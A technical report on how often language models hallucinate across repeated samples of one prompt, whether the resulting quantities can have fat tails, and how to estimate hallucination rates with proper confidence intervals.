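# Whether Hallucinations Across Repeated Samples of One Prompt Are Fat-Tailed, and How to Measure Their Frequency Without Manual Labelling

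## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. It picks each piece partly at random, so sending the same prompt twice can produce two different answers, and some of those answers may be false. Researchers call a fluent, plausible falsehood a hallucination. The question is how often hallucinations occur when someone sends one prompt to one model many times, and whether extreme results are common enough to count as a "fat tail". A related practical question is how to measure either without paying people to read and label every answer.

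In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because the birthday is in autumn. They also asked the model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten independent trials.

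### How one prompt yields many answers

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator chooses. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, the most likely token rises to 87% and the least likely falls below 2%. At T = 2, the probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19%. Lower temperatures therefore concentrate probability on the most likely token, while higher ones spread it more evenly. As T approaches zero, the most likely token is chosen every time, which is called greedy decoding. Many systems also drop the least likely tokens before sampling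 (nucleus sampling).

After drawing a token, the program appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. An early token can therefore limit the rest of the answer. Once the program has drawn "15" as the day, every possible completion is a date on the fifteenth. One prompt with fixed settings defines a probability distribution over complete answers, and each sample is one draw from it. The samples are independent as long as every request starts a new conversation.

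How much answers vary depends on the model as well as the temperature. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) compares LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models, which also use random draws but fill in an answer over several passes instead of strictly left to right. Each model answered every prompt under three random seeds. Among the prompts where both hallucinated, LLaDA repeated one wrong answer on 69.8%, while Dream did so on only 19.1% and gave diverse answers on 63.7%. Three draws are too few to distinguish an answer that a model always gives from one it gives four times in five, but the contrast between the models is large. A self-consistent error is a false answer that a model repeats in all or nearly all samples.

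Responses can differ in wording but give the same answer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) compared a Llama model's responses to the same questions under different decoding settings, such as temperature. The text matched exactly only 34% of the time, but the labels for the type of error agreed 85% of the time.

### What counts as a hallucination

"Hallucination" has no agreed definition. Early work on machine-written text used the word for output unfaithful to a source, such as a summary containing a claim that was not in the article. As general-purpose chatbots spread, many researchers began using it for false statements about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this second sense in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, where they describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods".

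The two senses do not always agree. A summary may add a true fact that is not in the document, which is unsupported but not false, or repeat the document's own mistake, which is false but supported. From here on, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false, or that the documents it was given do not support. Both cases fall under that definition, but most studies test only for falsehood or only for lack of support, so it helps to check which before comparing their numbers.

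The established labels don't help much here because papers define them differently. According to Kim and colleagues, early surveys used "intrinsic" for a hallucination that contradicts the source text and "extrinsic" for one that adds something that cannot be verified from the source. In the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, "extrinsic" means contradicting the training data or external reality. Definitions of "confabulation" differ even more. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word for arbitrary answers that disagree with one another across repeated samples. Kim and colleagues use it for a confident error that rewording the question or changing the settings never corrects, whether or not the wrong answers agree.

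A refusal counts as a sample without a hallucination and stays in the denominator, following Kalai and colleagues, who treat "I don't know" as a valid response. If a hundred samples contain 20 correct answers, 30 false ones and 50 refusals, the hallucination rate is 30%. The error rate among attempted answers is 60%, and an ordinary accuracy score, which marks refusals as failures, would give a failure rate of 80%.

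This choice affects real comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's own summary of this research, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain when uncertain. This is true, but a program that always outputs "I don't know" would be useless despite having a hallucination rate of zero.

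A hedged wrong guess ("I'm not sure, but maybe 1987") is hard to classify. Kim and colleagues group it with refusals because the hedge warns the reader to check, and this report does the same in its count. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

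A single sentence in the instructions can move a third of the errors into another category. Kim and colleagues took questions that two models had answered wrongly and asked them again in many wordings. Without an invitation to admit uncertainty, the models gave confident errors under every wording for 36% of these questions. Adding one instruction that invited "I don't know" reduced that share to 4% and raised the share with expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. Because this experiment varied the prompt, it does not show how often a single prompt would draw a hedge.

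The last convention is for long answers. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods. Under that rule, length alone raises the error rate. If a biography makes twenty claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being false, it has a 64% chance of containing at least one falsehood. Kalai and colleagues add that it would be natural to measure degrees of hallucination by the number of errors. That count behaves differently in the tail.

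### The rate for one prompt, and three distributions

The hallucination rate p of a prompt is the probability that one sample contains a hallucination:

p = Σ P(answer | prompt), summed over all answers that contain a hallucination

The hallucination rate p depends on the model, the prompt and the settings. Changing the temperature changes p. Greedy decoding gives the same answer each time, apart from small computational irregularities, so p can only be 0 or 1, even for a prompt whose rate under ordinary sampling is 0.3.

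Published rates are usually something else, an average of p over many prompts. With μ for the share of each prompt in the test set, the theory of Kalai and colleagues works with

average error rate = Σ μ(prompt) · p(prompt)

An average hallucination rate of 10% could come from a model that errs one time in ten on every prompt, or from one that always errs on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. Asking again and comparing the answers can expose errors in the first model but not in the second. In the best-known theoretical result in this area, Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has just finished its first stage of training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This puts a lower bound on the average but doesn't determine p for any particular person's birthday.

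So a claim that "hallucinations are fat-tailed" could refer to any of three distributions:

| Distribution | Held fixed | What varies | One data point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over samples | model, prompt, settings | the random draw | one answer, hallucinated or not |
| Over prompts | model, settings | the prompt | the rate p of one prompt |
| Over severity | the model, sometimes also the prompt | how bad the error is | the score or cost of one error |

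Hallucination rates vary widely between prompts. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that mention nonexistent software components. Pooled over the models, the share of prompts on which they fabricated details ranged from 94% for packages in npm, the JavaScript registry, to 33% for Java interfaces. Differences between prompts explained 34% of the variance in outcomes. A user who generalized from one npm prompt to Java would be badly wrong. However, these figures don't show how answers to the same npm prompt vary across samples.

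Errors also differ in severity, which an error rate does not measure. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 queries from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication), in half-point steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 0.586. Wang summarized the upper end of each model's scores with a slope b, borrowed from earthquake statistics, where a lower value means that errors become rare more slowly as severity rises. The slope was 0.655 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.122 for Ministral-14B. Taken literally, these slopes mean that each extra point of severity divides the number of errors at or above that level by about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 for Ministral-14B.

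That is decent evidence that frequency and severity can vary separately, though other language models scored the full set and agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.545 for the averaged scores, where 1 is perfect agreement). It is not evidence about repeated samples, because Wang used greedy decoding and took one answer per query, so the spread in severity is across prompts.

Two further papers report long or heavy tails, but in other quantities. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that a few invented medical codes recur often and a great many appear only a few times each. This long tail describes which falsehoods appear, and the genuine codes follow a similar curve. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) has the right design, with 100 repeated generations for each of ten prompts in each of four task settings, but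 it measures answer length. Its comparison of five "heavy" prompts with the rest in each setting is also weaker than it looks, because the heavy prompts are the ones with the largest ratio of longest to median answer, and a group picked that way will show a broader right tail than the rest in almost any data.

### Thin, heavy and fat tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end. Whether the tail is fat depends on how fast P(X > x), the probability that X exceeds a level x, shrinks as x grows.

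A tail is thin if it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, meaning that there are positive constants C and λ with

P(X > x) ≤ C · e^(−λx) for all large x

A tail is heavy if no exponential bounds it in this way. However small a positive λ one picks,

e^(λx) · P(X > x) has no upper bound as x grows

A tail is fat if it shrinks like a power of x:

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α) for large x, with α > 0

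Human height has a thin tail. No adult is twice as tall as the average, and adding the tallest person alive to a room of a thousand people barely changes the mean. Wealth has a fat tail, at least approximately. Many people own a hundred times the average, and one billionaire can own more than everyone else in the room combined. Under a power law with exponent α = 2, the probability of exceeding a level always falls to a quarter when the level doubles. An exponential tail shrinks much faster. At x = 10, e^(−x) is about 0.005%, while x^(−2) is 1%. At x = 20, they are about two in a billion and 0.25%. The exponent α also determines how reliable averages are, since the variance is infinite for α ≤ 2 and the mean itself is infinite for α ≤ 1.

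Fat-tailed distributions are a subset of heavy-tailed ones. The log-normal is the standard example of a distribution that is heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed, because its tail eventually falls faster than any power of x but more slowly than any exponential.

Some writers treat "fat" and "heavy" as synonyms, some count the log-normal as fat, and some reserve "heavy" for infinite variance. Wang calls a severity distribution heavy-tailed if it decays more slowly than an exponential across the eight positive steps of the scale, and acknowledges that a bounded scale rules out claims about the true far end of the tail. A pure power law was not the best description of any of the 21 models. This report uses "heavy" for tails that decay more slowly than every exponential and "fat" for power-law tails, so Wang's result does not establish a fat tail for any of the models.

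### Two difficulties

Asking whether hallucinations are fat-tailed requires a quantity that can take very large values. Whether a sample contains a hallucination is a variable that can only be 0 or 1, so it cannot have a fat tail. The number of samples that contain a hallucination, out of n independent samples of one prompt, cannot exceed n and clusters around np with thin tails, where p is the probability that a single sample contains one.

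The other difficulty is that p is a sum over false answers, so measuring it requires deciding which answers are false. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues start from a given set of errors, which they say avoids complications of definition. Someone measuring a rate has no such set. Adam Kalai can check a claim about his own birthday, but most prompts have no answer key at hand, and any mistakes made by the programs used in its place directly affect the estimate of p.

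## Which quantities can have a fat tail

### The number of hallucinated samples

Suppose someone sends one prompt to a model n times, each time in a new conversation, and every answer has the same probability p of containing a hallucination. The number of hallucinated answers, X, then behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. It follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

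The mean is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). If p = 0.02 and n = 1,000, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so most batches of 1,000 answers will contain between 11 and 29 hallucinated ones.

A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability of a much larger count. For any share a above p,

P(X ≥ an) ≤ e^(−nD), where D = a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

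D is zero when a equals p and grows as a moves away from it. For 40 or more hallucinated answers, a = 0.04 and D ≈ 0.0079, so the bound is e^(−7.9), or about 0.0004. The exact probability is roughly a tenth of that. For 60 or more, the bound is about two in a trillion. Raising the threshold from 40 to 60 therefore divides the bound by roughly 150 million, whereas under a power law with α = 2 it would divide the probability by 2.25.

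This argument assumes that p is constant. Suppose the provider switches between two versions of the model without announcing it, so that p is 0.01 in half of the batches and 0.03 in the other half. The mean count is still 20, but the standard deviation rises to about 11, and about 2% of batches have 40 or more hallucinated answers, roughly 500 times as many as before. This extra variation is called overdispersion. The count still has a thin tail within each half, but someone who saw such a batch without knowing that p varies might conclude that hallucinations are fat-tailed.

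### The share of samples

Dividing the count by n gives the share of samples that are hallucinated. This share cannot have a fat tail in the strict sense, because it lies between 0 and 1 and so has zero probability of exceeding 1. The same is true of p across prompts. A model could have a rate near 1 on a large fraction of prompts, but that would concentrate probability near 1 rather than produce a power-law tail.

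A share can settle on a high value and stay there. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, studied reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. To decide when a model could stop reasoning, they repeatedly drew short answers from the same intermediate point and checked how many agreed. They apply the Chernoff bound to a wrong answer with true probability q. If q is below the required level of agreement, the chance that the wrong answer reaches that level falls exponentially with the number of draws. With q = 0.3 and a required agreement of 60%, the bound is about 10% for 12 draws and about five in a billion for 100. If q is above 60%, extra draws make the false agreement more certain. The binomial model can therefore represent self-consistent errors as prompts on which one wrong answer has a very high probability.

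If a prompt's hallucination rate is p, the average number of samples until the first hallucination is 1/p, which has no upper limit. When prompts with very different rates are mixed, these waiting times can have a fat tail even though the rates cannot.

### The amount of false text in one answer

An answer can contain one false word or three false paragraphs, so the amount of false text has a wider range than a yes-or-no label. False tokens also come in runs, which makes large amounts of false text more common than they would be if errors were independent.

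Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, modelled these runs with data from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked the passages that contradict a source document or lack support in it. The model is a chain with two states, faithful and hallucinated, and the state of each token depends only on the state of the token before it. Itkin estimated two probabilities by counting neighbouring pairs of tokens:

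- After a faithful token, the next token is hallucinated with probability 0.0044.
- After a hallucinated token, the next token is also hallucinated with probability 0.907.

A run ends at each step with probability 1 − 0.907 = 0.093, so its average length is 1/0.093, or about 11 tokens. The probability that a run lasts longer than k tokens is 0.907^k, so the tail is exponential. This probability halves about every seven tokens, so 0.8% of runs are longer than 50 tokens and about 0.006% are longer than 100.

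The variance of the total takes a little more work. In the long run, the share of hallucinated tokens is

s = 0.0044 / (0.0044 + 0.093) ≈ 4.5%

The correlation between the labels of two neighbouring tokens is r = 0.907 − 0.0044 = 0.9026, and between tokens k places apart it is r^k. Adding up the correlations between all pairs in a long text of T tokens gives

variance ≈ T · s(1 − s) · (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = T · s(1 − s) · (1 + r)/(1 − r)

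The factors before the last one give the binomial variance for independent tokens. The last factor is 1.9026/0.0974, so clustering multiplies the variance by about 20. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the mean is 45 hallucinated tokens with or without clustering, but clustering raises the standard deviation from 6.6 to about 29.

Clustering adds a lot of spread but doesn't produce a fat tail. A thousand tokens from this chain give about as much information about the average as 51 independent tokens would. The probability that the hallucinated share reaches any given level above 4.5% still falls exponentially as the text gets longer. Clustering makes that decline slower, but doesn't change it to a power law.

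The chain may not describe real runs well enough for its tail to be trusted. Itkin's companion paper, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), reports that 13,277 runs in RAGTruth have a median length of 5 tokens, a mean of 9.4 and a standard deviation of 14.8. A chain with the same mean would have a median of 7 and a standard deviation of 8.9, and 10.5% of its runs would be longer than 20 tokens, compared with 9.2% of real runs. Real runs are therefore more often short and slightly less often longer than 20 tokens, yet their lengths vary much more, probably because a small number are very long.

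Itkin tested the chain against versions with a longer memory, in which a token's state depends on the previous two, three or four tokens. Each extra token of memory improved the fit by about 0.3% (0.33%, 0.30%, 0.32%), and Itkin concludes that the simple chain is sufficient. That seems right for detecting where hallucinations start, which is the paper's subject, but the result is less reassuring about the tail, because the gains didn't shrink as the memory grew. One might expect such steady gains if the chance of a run continuing depended on how long it had already lasted. A mixture of short-lived and long-lived runs would produce both this pattern and the excess variance, and a mixture of a few exponentials still has an exponential tail. The published summary figures are not enough to distinguish such a mixture from a distribution with a heavier tail.

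The answers in the data average only about 120 tokens, which cuts off long runs, and come from only six models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation. The answers also respond to many prompts, so the variation includes differences between prompts as well as between samples.

Answer length alone could give the total a fat tail, without any contribution from the runs. If 4.5% of tokens are hallucinated regardless of length, a very long answer will contain a lot of false text, and the total will have the same kind of tail as the length. *Robust Length Prediction* measured lengths over repeated generations but did not establish that they follow a power law. In any case, every system limits the number of tokens in an answer.

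### Errors that cause more errors

In the chain, a false token makes the next token likely to be false, but it has no further effect once the run has ended. A false claim can also lead to separate false claims later. For example, if a model states the wrong founding year for a company, it may later give the wrong age for the company and the wrong chief executive at the time.

Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, describe a system that answered questions about heating and cooling equipment. When a single model call handled several parts of an analysis, an early mistake carried over into the later parts and produced a coherent but wrong report. If a list has ten independent items, each correct with probability 0.9, the whole list is correct 35% of the time. Freeman and colleagues point out that real errors are not independent, and say that clustering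 can make a fully correct output less likely than that. This can only happen if the cascade also lowers the average accuracy. If accuracy stays at 90% and the ten items always succeed or fail together, 90% of lists are fully correct and the other 10% contain ten errors each. The average is still one error per list, but the errors are concentrated in fewer lists.

A branching process is the standard model for how bad those answers can get. Each error directly causes a random number of further errors, with average m, and each of those does the same. The first error causes m errors on average, these cause m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade, including the first error, is

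1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

This gives 2 errors for m = 0.5, 10 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99.

The tail depends on m much more sharply than the average does. If the number of direct follow-on errors has a Poisson distribution (the usual choice for counts of independent rare events), the probability that a cascade contains exactly n errors is, for large n,

P(size = n) ≈ n^(−3/2) · e^(−cn) / (m√(2π)), where c = m − 1 − ln m

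For m below 1, c is positive and the exponential eventually wins, so the tail is thin. At m = 1, c is zero and only the power of n remains. Summing over all larger sizes then gives

P(size ≥ n) ≈ 0.8 · n^(−1/2)

This is a fat tail with α = 1/2, so the mean is infinite. Any distribution of follow-on errors with a finite variance gives the same exponent, not just the Poisson. About 8% of cascades would reach 100 errors and 0.8% would reach 10,000. For m = 0.5, the chance of reaching 100 is about two in a hundred billion.

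In practice, values of m just below 1 are hard to distinguish from 1. At m = 0.9, c is about 0.005, so the exponential decay only becomes important at around 200 errors, and about 1.7% of cascades reach 100. Few answers have room for 200 separate errors, so a plot of cascade sizes from ordinary answers would look close to a power law whether m was 0.9 or 1. The maximum length of an answer cuts off the tail in both cases. The shape changes when m is above 1. At m = 1.1, about 18% of first errors start a cascade that would only stop when the answer ended, so the distribution would have a lump at the size limit set by the answer's length.

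There is good evidence that errors raise the chance of later errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment with long tasks in which researchers inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more mistakes they inserted, the lower the model's accuracy at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Because the researchers controlled the number of mistakes, the result can't be explained by difficult tasks producing more errors throughout. However, the mistakes were artificial, and *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes the related criticism that the experiment had no outside environment in which an error could have real effects.

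Recognizing the mistake doesn't reliably help. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that when models correctly judged a draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle to be wrong, some Nemotron models partly recovered and some did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse.

Many later errors repeat earlier ones. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation, and more than 75% of their wrong choices matched one of those earlier answers. Some matches would occur by chance because each question has few wrong options. Repetition still matters for counting, because a cascade of 20 errors could be one falsehood stated 20 times.

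Jiang and colleagues came closest to observing cascades directly. They used one language model to find the errors in a reasoning trace and another to score, from 1 to 5, how likely an earlier error was to have led to a later one. They treated the nearest earlier error with a score of at least 4 as the later error's "parent", and an error without a parent started a new tree. The scoring model agreed with human experts on whether two errors were linked in 94% of 500 pairs. For the model Qwen3-8B, the average tree contained between 2.1 and 8.4 errors, depending on the question set and on whether the trace was the model's first attempt at a solution or a later one.

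Inverting 1/(1 − m) for those sizes gives values of m between 0.52 and 0.88. Any finite tree would give a value below 1, because a tree with N errors has N − 1 links and so averages 1 − 1/N links per error, however explosive the underlying process is. These values therefore don't show that m is below 1. The traces are also finite, so they don't record the largest cascades in full.

Jiang and colleagues use a branching process in their theory and report a "reproduction rate" of 0.009 to 0.126. This rate is not m, because it divides each error's number of direct follow-on errors by a measure of depth in the tree. If m were 0.126, the average cascade would contain 1.14 errors, but in their results the trees with that reproduction rate contained an average of 8.4.

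Their intervention is more informative. They copied the model's state partway through a trace, corrected the first error of a tree in one copy, and let both copies continue. The corrected copy had 42% as many errors per tree as the uncorrected one. When they corrected only a later error and left its ancestor in place, in 84% of cases the ancestor led to at least one new error within the next 15 steps. These results support a causal link, at least for mistakes in mathematical and scientific reasoning. Whether invented facts spread in the same way is an open question.

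Other measures capture part of m. *ReCAPA* (2026) defines an Error Propagation Rate as the extra probability of an error k steps after the first one, compared with similar runs that had no error at that point. Each value covers only one k, but summing over all later steps would give the average number of extra errors, direct and indirect. In a branching process that total equals m/(1 − m), so one could solve for m. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows hallucinations through a pipeline of four models, each working on the previous one's output, and finds that 23.7% escape detection. This survival rate measures how long falsehoods last, not how many new ones they create.

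There is also a difficulty with treating m as a single number. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proposes that every earlier error adds a constant c to the probability of failure at each later step:

q(t) ≈ q₀ + c · [q(1) + q(2) + … + q(t − 1)]

Here q(t) is the probability of an error at step t and q₀ is its value when all earlier steps are correct. The solution is q₀ · (1 + c)^(t − 1), so the probability of an error grows exponentially with length. An error with R steps remaining directly causes cR others on average, so an early error has a larger m than a late one. With indirect effects included, the cascade averages (1 + c)^R errors, counting the first. If c = 0.001, that is 2.7 errors when 1,000 steps remain and about 148 when 5,000 remain. The paper offers the equation as a rough illustration and does not fit c to data, and the approximation fails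 once q(t) approaches 1. But if it is even roughly right, an m measured on short answers would be a poor guide to m on long ones.

Not all errors spread. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) treats one kind of carrying mistake in long additions as a coin flip at each opportunity, and for some models this matches the number of successful carries before the first mistake. The match shows that the risk stays constant until the first mistake, but it can't show what happens afterwards, which is what m describes. Itkin's work on RAGTruth is more relevant because it tested a self-exciting model, in which each hallucination temporarily raises the chance of more. That model did no better than the two-state chain, which suggests there is little spread from one run to the next in short answers based on a document. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors in long repetitive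 tasks accumulated faster than in proportion to length, which suggests that they do spread. However, its statistical model links every position to every other symmetrically, so it can't show which errors caused which.

None of these studies measures m for hallucinations, let alone over repeated samples of one prompt. Cascades would produce a power law only if m were very close to 1, and nothing known about language models would keep it there. The evidence doesn't rule out cascades, but a thin tail with a large spread seems more likely.

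### Harm

The number of hallucinated samples, the amount of false text and the size of a cascade are all limited by the number of samples or the length of the answer. Harm has no such limit, because a short false statement can do a lot of damage. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a wrong diagnosis that makes a large industrial chiller switch on and off too often. A diagnosis that might take up one sentence can therefore lead to early bearing failure, expensive repairs and damage to the supplier's reputation.

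Let H be the harm from one hallucinated answer, and suppose that correct answers do no harm. For a single sample,

P(harm > x) = p · P(H > x)

If H has a fat tail with exponent α, the harm from a random sample has a fat tail with the same exponent. Reducing p makes every level of harm less likely by the same factor but does not change the tail's shape. This is the main reason to treat frequency and severity separately.

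As a made-up example, suppose that p = 0.02 and each hallucination costs at least $100, with P(H > x) = (x/100)^(−1.5). The average hallucination then costs $300, so 1,000 samples cost $6,000 on average. Each hallucination has a 0.001 chance of costing more than $10,000, so about 2% of batches of 1,000 samples contain one that does. That single hallucination costs more than an entire average batch. The number of hallucinations in its batch would probably still be around 20.

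A loss always has some practical limit, such as the value of the building or the assets of the company. But that limit can be thousands or millions of times the typical loss, so losses can follow a power law over a wide range. The range for false text is much narrower, because a 1,000-token answer can contain only about 90 times as many false tokens as an average run.

The harm H can have a fat tail, but that doesn't establish that it does. For a fixed prompt, H depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it, so two people who receive the same false diagnosis may suffer very different losses. If the prompt asks for a word that rhymes with "orange", H is small no matter how often the model invents a rhyme. Severity scores such as Wang's measure the answer instead of its consequences, so they cannot show whether H has a fat tail.

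| Quantity | Upper limit | Possible tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether one sample is hallucinated | 1 | None |
| Number of hallucinated samples out of n, with fixed p | n | Thin |
| Share of samples hallucinated | 1 | None beyond 1; values can pile up near the limit |
| False tokens in one answer, under the two-state chain | Length of the answer | Thin, with about 20 times the binomial variance in long texts |
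| Errors in a cascade, m < 1 | Maximum answer length | Thin, but hard to tell from fat when m is near 1 |
| Errors in a cascade, m = 1 | Maximum answer length | Fat (α = 1/2) up to the limit |
| Errors in a cascade, m > 1 | Maximum answer length | Some cascades run to the limit |
| Harm from one sample | No natural limit | Could be fat; depends on how people use the answer |

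## Sampling one prompt and estimating its hallucination rate

Under the binomial model, anyone who can label the answers can estimate p by counting the hallucinations. If we assume for now that every label is correct, two problems remain: keeping p constant during sampling and working out how far the estimate could be from p.

### Drawing the samples

Everything the model receives can affect p, so all of it has to stay the same:

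- **Model version.** Use a dated version. The provider can point a general name such as "latest" to a different model at any time.
- **Instructions and tools.** Fix the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message) and the list of tools, such as web search.
- **Sampling settings.** Fix the temperature and any rule for dropping unlikely tokens. Leave the random seed unset or change it for every request, because a fixed seed can return the same answer each time.
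- **Length limit.** A low limit can cut an answer off before it reaches a false claim.
- **Context.** Start a new conversation for every sample and turn off any memory feature.

Some of these settings are easy to miss. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, set a temperature of 0.2 and a limit of 768 tokens but left the other sampling settings at the provider's defaults. They did not retain the provider's exact model revision, numerical precision or hardware. Their software also added an instruction to the system prompt for one of the two models. Logging the request actually sent is therefore safer than relying on the script that produced it.

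Each record should contain the full answer, the time, the settings, the version identifier the provider returned and the reason the answer ended. Keeping the full text lets researchers change the definition of a failure later. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) collected 9,000 answers from Gemma 3N E4B, a small open-weight model, to harmful requests. The failure rate was 5.4% when only harmful answers counted and 19.5% when inadequate refusals counted too.

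Refusals stay in the denominator, but it helps to report their number separately. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of invented software packages, found refusal rates from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini at minimal reasoning effort, counting empty and unusable answers as refusals. If both models hallucinated in 10% of their remaining answers, their rates over all samples would be 9.9% and 6.8%. Unlike refusals, requests that fail for technical reasons produce no answer at all, so the simplest rule is to repeat them and log the failure.

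An estimate of p has to score every sample. *Place Matters* (2025), a study of legal questions, drew ten answers per query at temperature 0 because the answers still varied, but scored only the most frequent one. This measures how often the most frequent answer is wrong, which can be very different from p. Suppose a model gives one false answer 30% of the time and one correct answer otherwise. The false answer would be the majority in only about 5% of ten-sample sets and would tie in another 10%.

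### The estimate and its interval

If k of n samples contain a hallucination, the estimate and its standard error are

p̂ = k/n, SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The textbook 95% confidence interval, p̂ ± 1.96 · SE, should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments, but for rare events it does so much less often. If a sample contains no hallucinations, the standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 0%. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this happens 37% of the time, so the interval misses the true rate at least that often.

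Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated the problem with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 samples, the textbook 95% interval captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed count would not be surprising, using the standard error at that p instead of at p̂. The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all rates are equally likely and takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly and guarantees at least 95% coverage. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice, but it is a reasonable choice when underestimating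 the uncertainty would have serious consequences.

| 95% interval | 0 hallucinations in 300 | 6 hallucinations in 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | 0.4% to 3.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.3% | 0.9% to 4.3% |
| Exact | 0% to 1.2% | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| Bayesian | 0.01% to 1.2% | 0.9% to 4.3% |

Bootstrapping, which means resampling the observed data many times, doesn't help. If all 300 labels are "correct", every resample is all correct too, so the interval is again a single point. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

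When k = 0, there is a shortcut called the rule of three. The probability of seeing no hallucinations in n samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 samples contain no hallucinations, the 95% upper bound on the hallucination rate is about 1%. This is slightly lower than the upper limits in the table because it is one-sided, putting the whole 5% risk of error on one side. If five samples contain no hallucinations, rates of up to 45% remain plausible.

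### The cost of rare events

For rare events, an absolute margin of error is not very informative. An error of one percentage point is small if p is 30% but makes an estimate of 0.5% nearly useless. The relative standard error, r, is the standard error divided by p, and the number of samples needed to reach it is

n = (1 − p)/(p · r²)

For p = 0.01 and r = 10%, n is 9,900. It falls to 900 for p = 0.1 and rises to 99,900 for p = 0.001. In all three cases, the expected number of hallucinations is between 90 and 100, because the precision depends almost entirely on how many hallucinations the sample contains.

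Broadwater's experiments used about 1,800 tokens per sample, half of them for the answer and half for a second model to judge it. At that rate, 9,900 samples would take about 18 million tokens.

General-purpose bounds can be even more expensive. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, study a model that suggests responses to cyberattacks, and define a hallucinated action as one that makes no progress towards recovery. For L independent samples, they use Hoeffding's inequality to show that

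P(true rate ≥ measured rate + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L)

For ε = 0.01 and a 5% risk of error, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 samples, even if none of them contains a hallucination. The rule of three requires 300 in that case. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible rate, including rates near 50%, where the counts vary most, so it requires many more samples than necessary when p is small.

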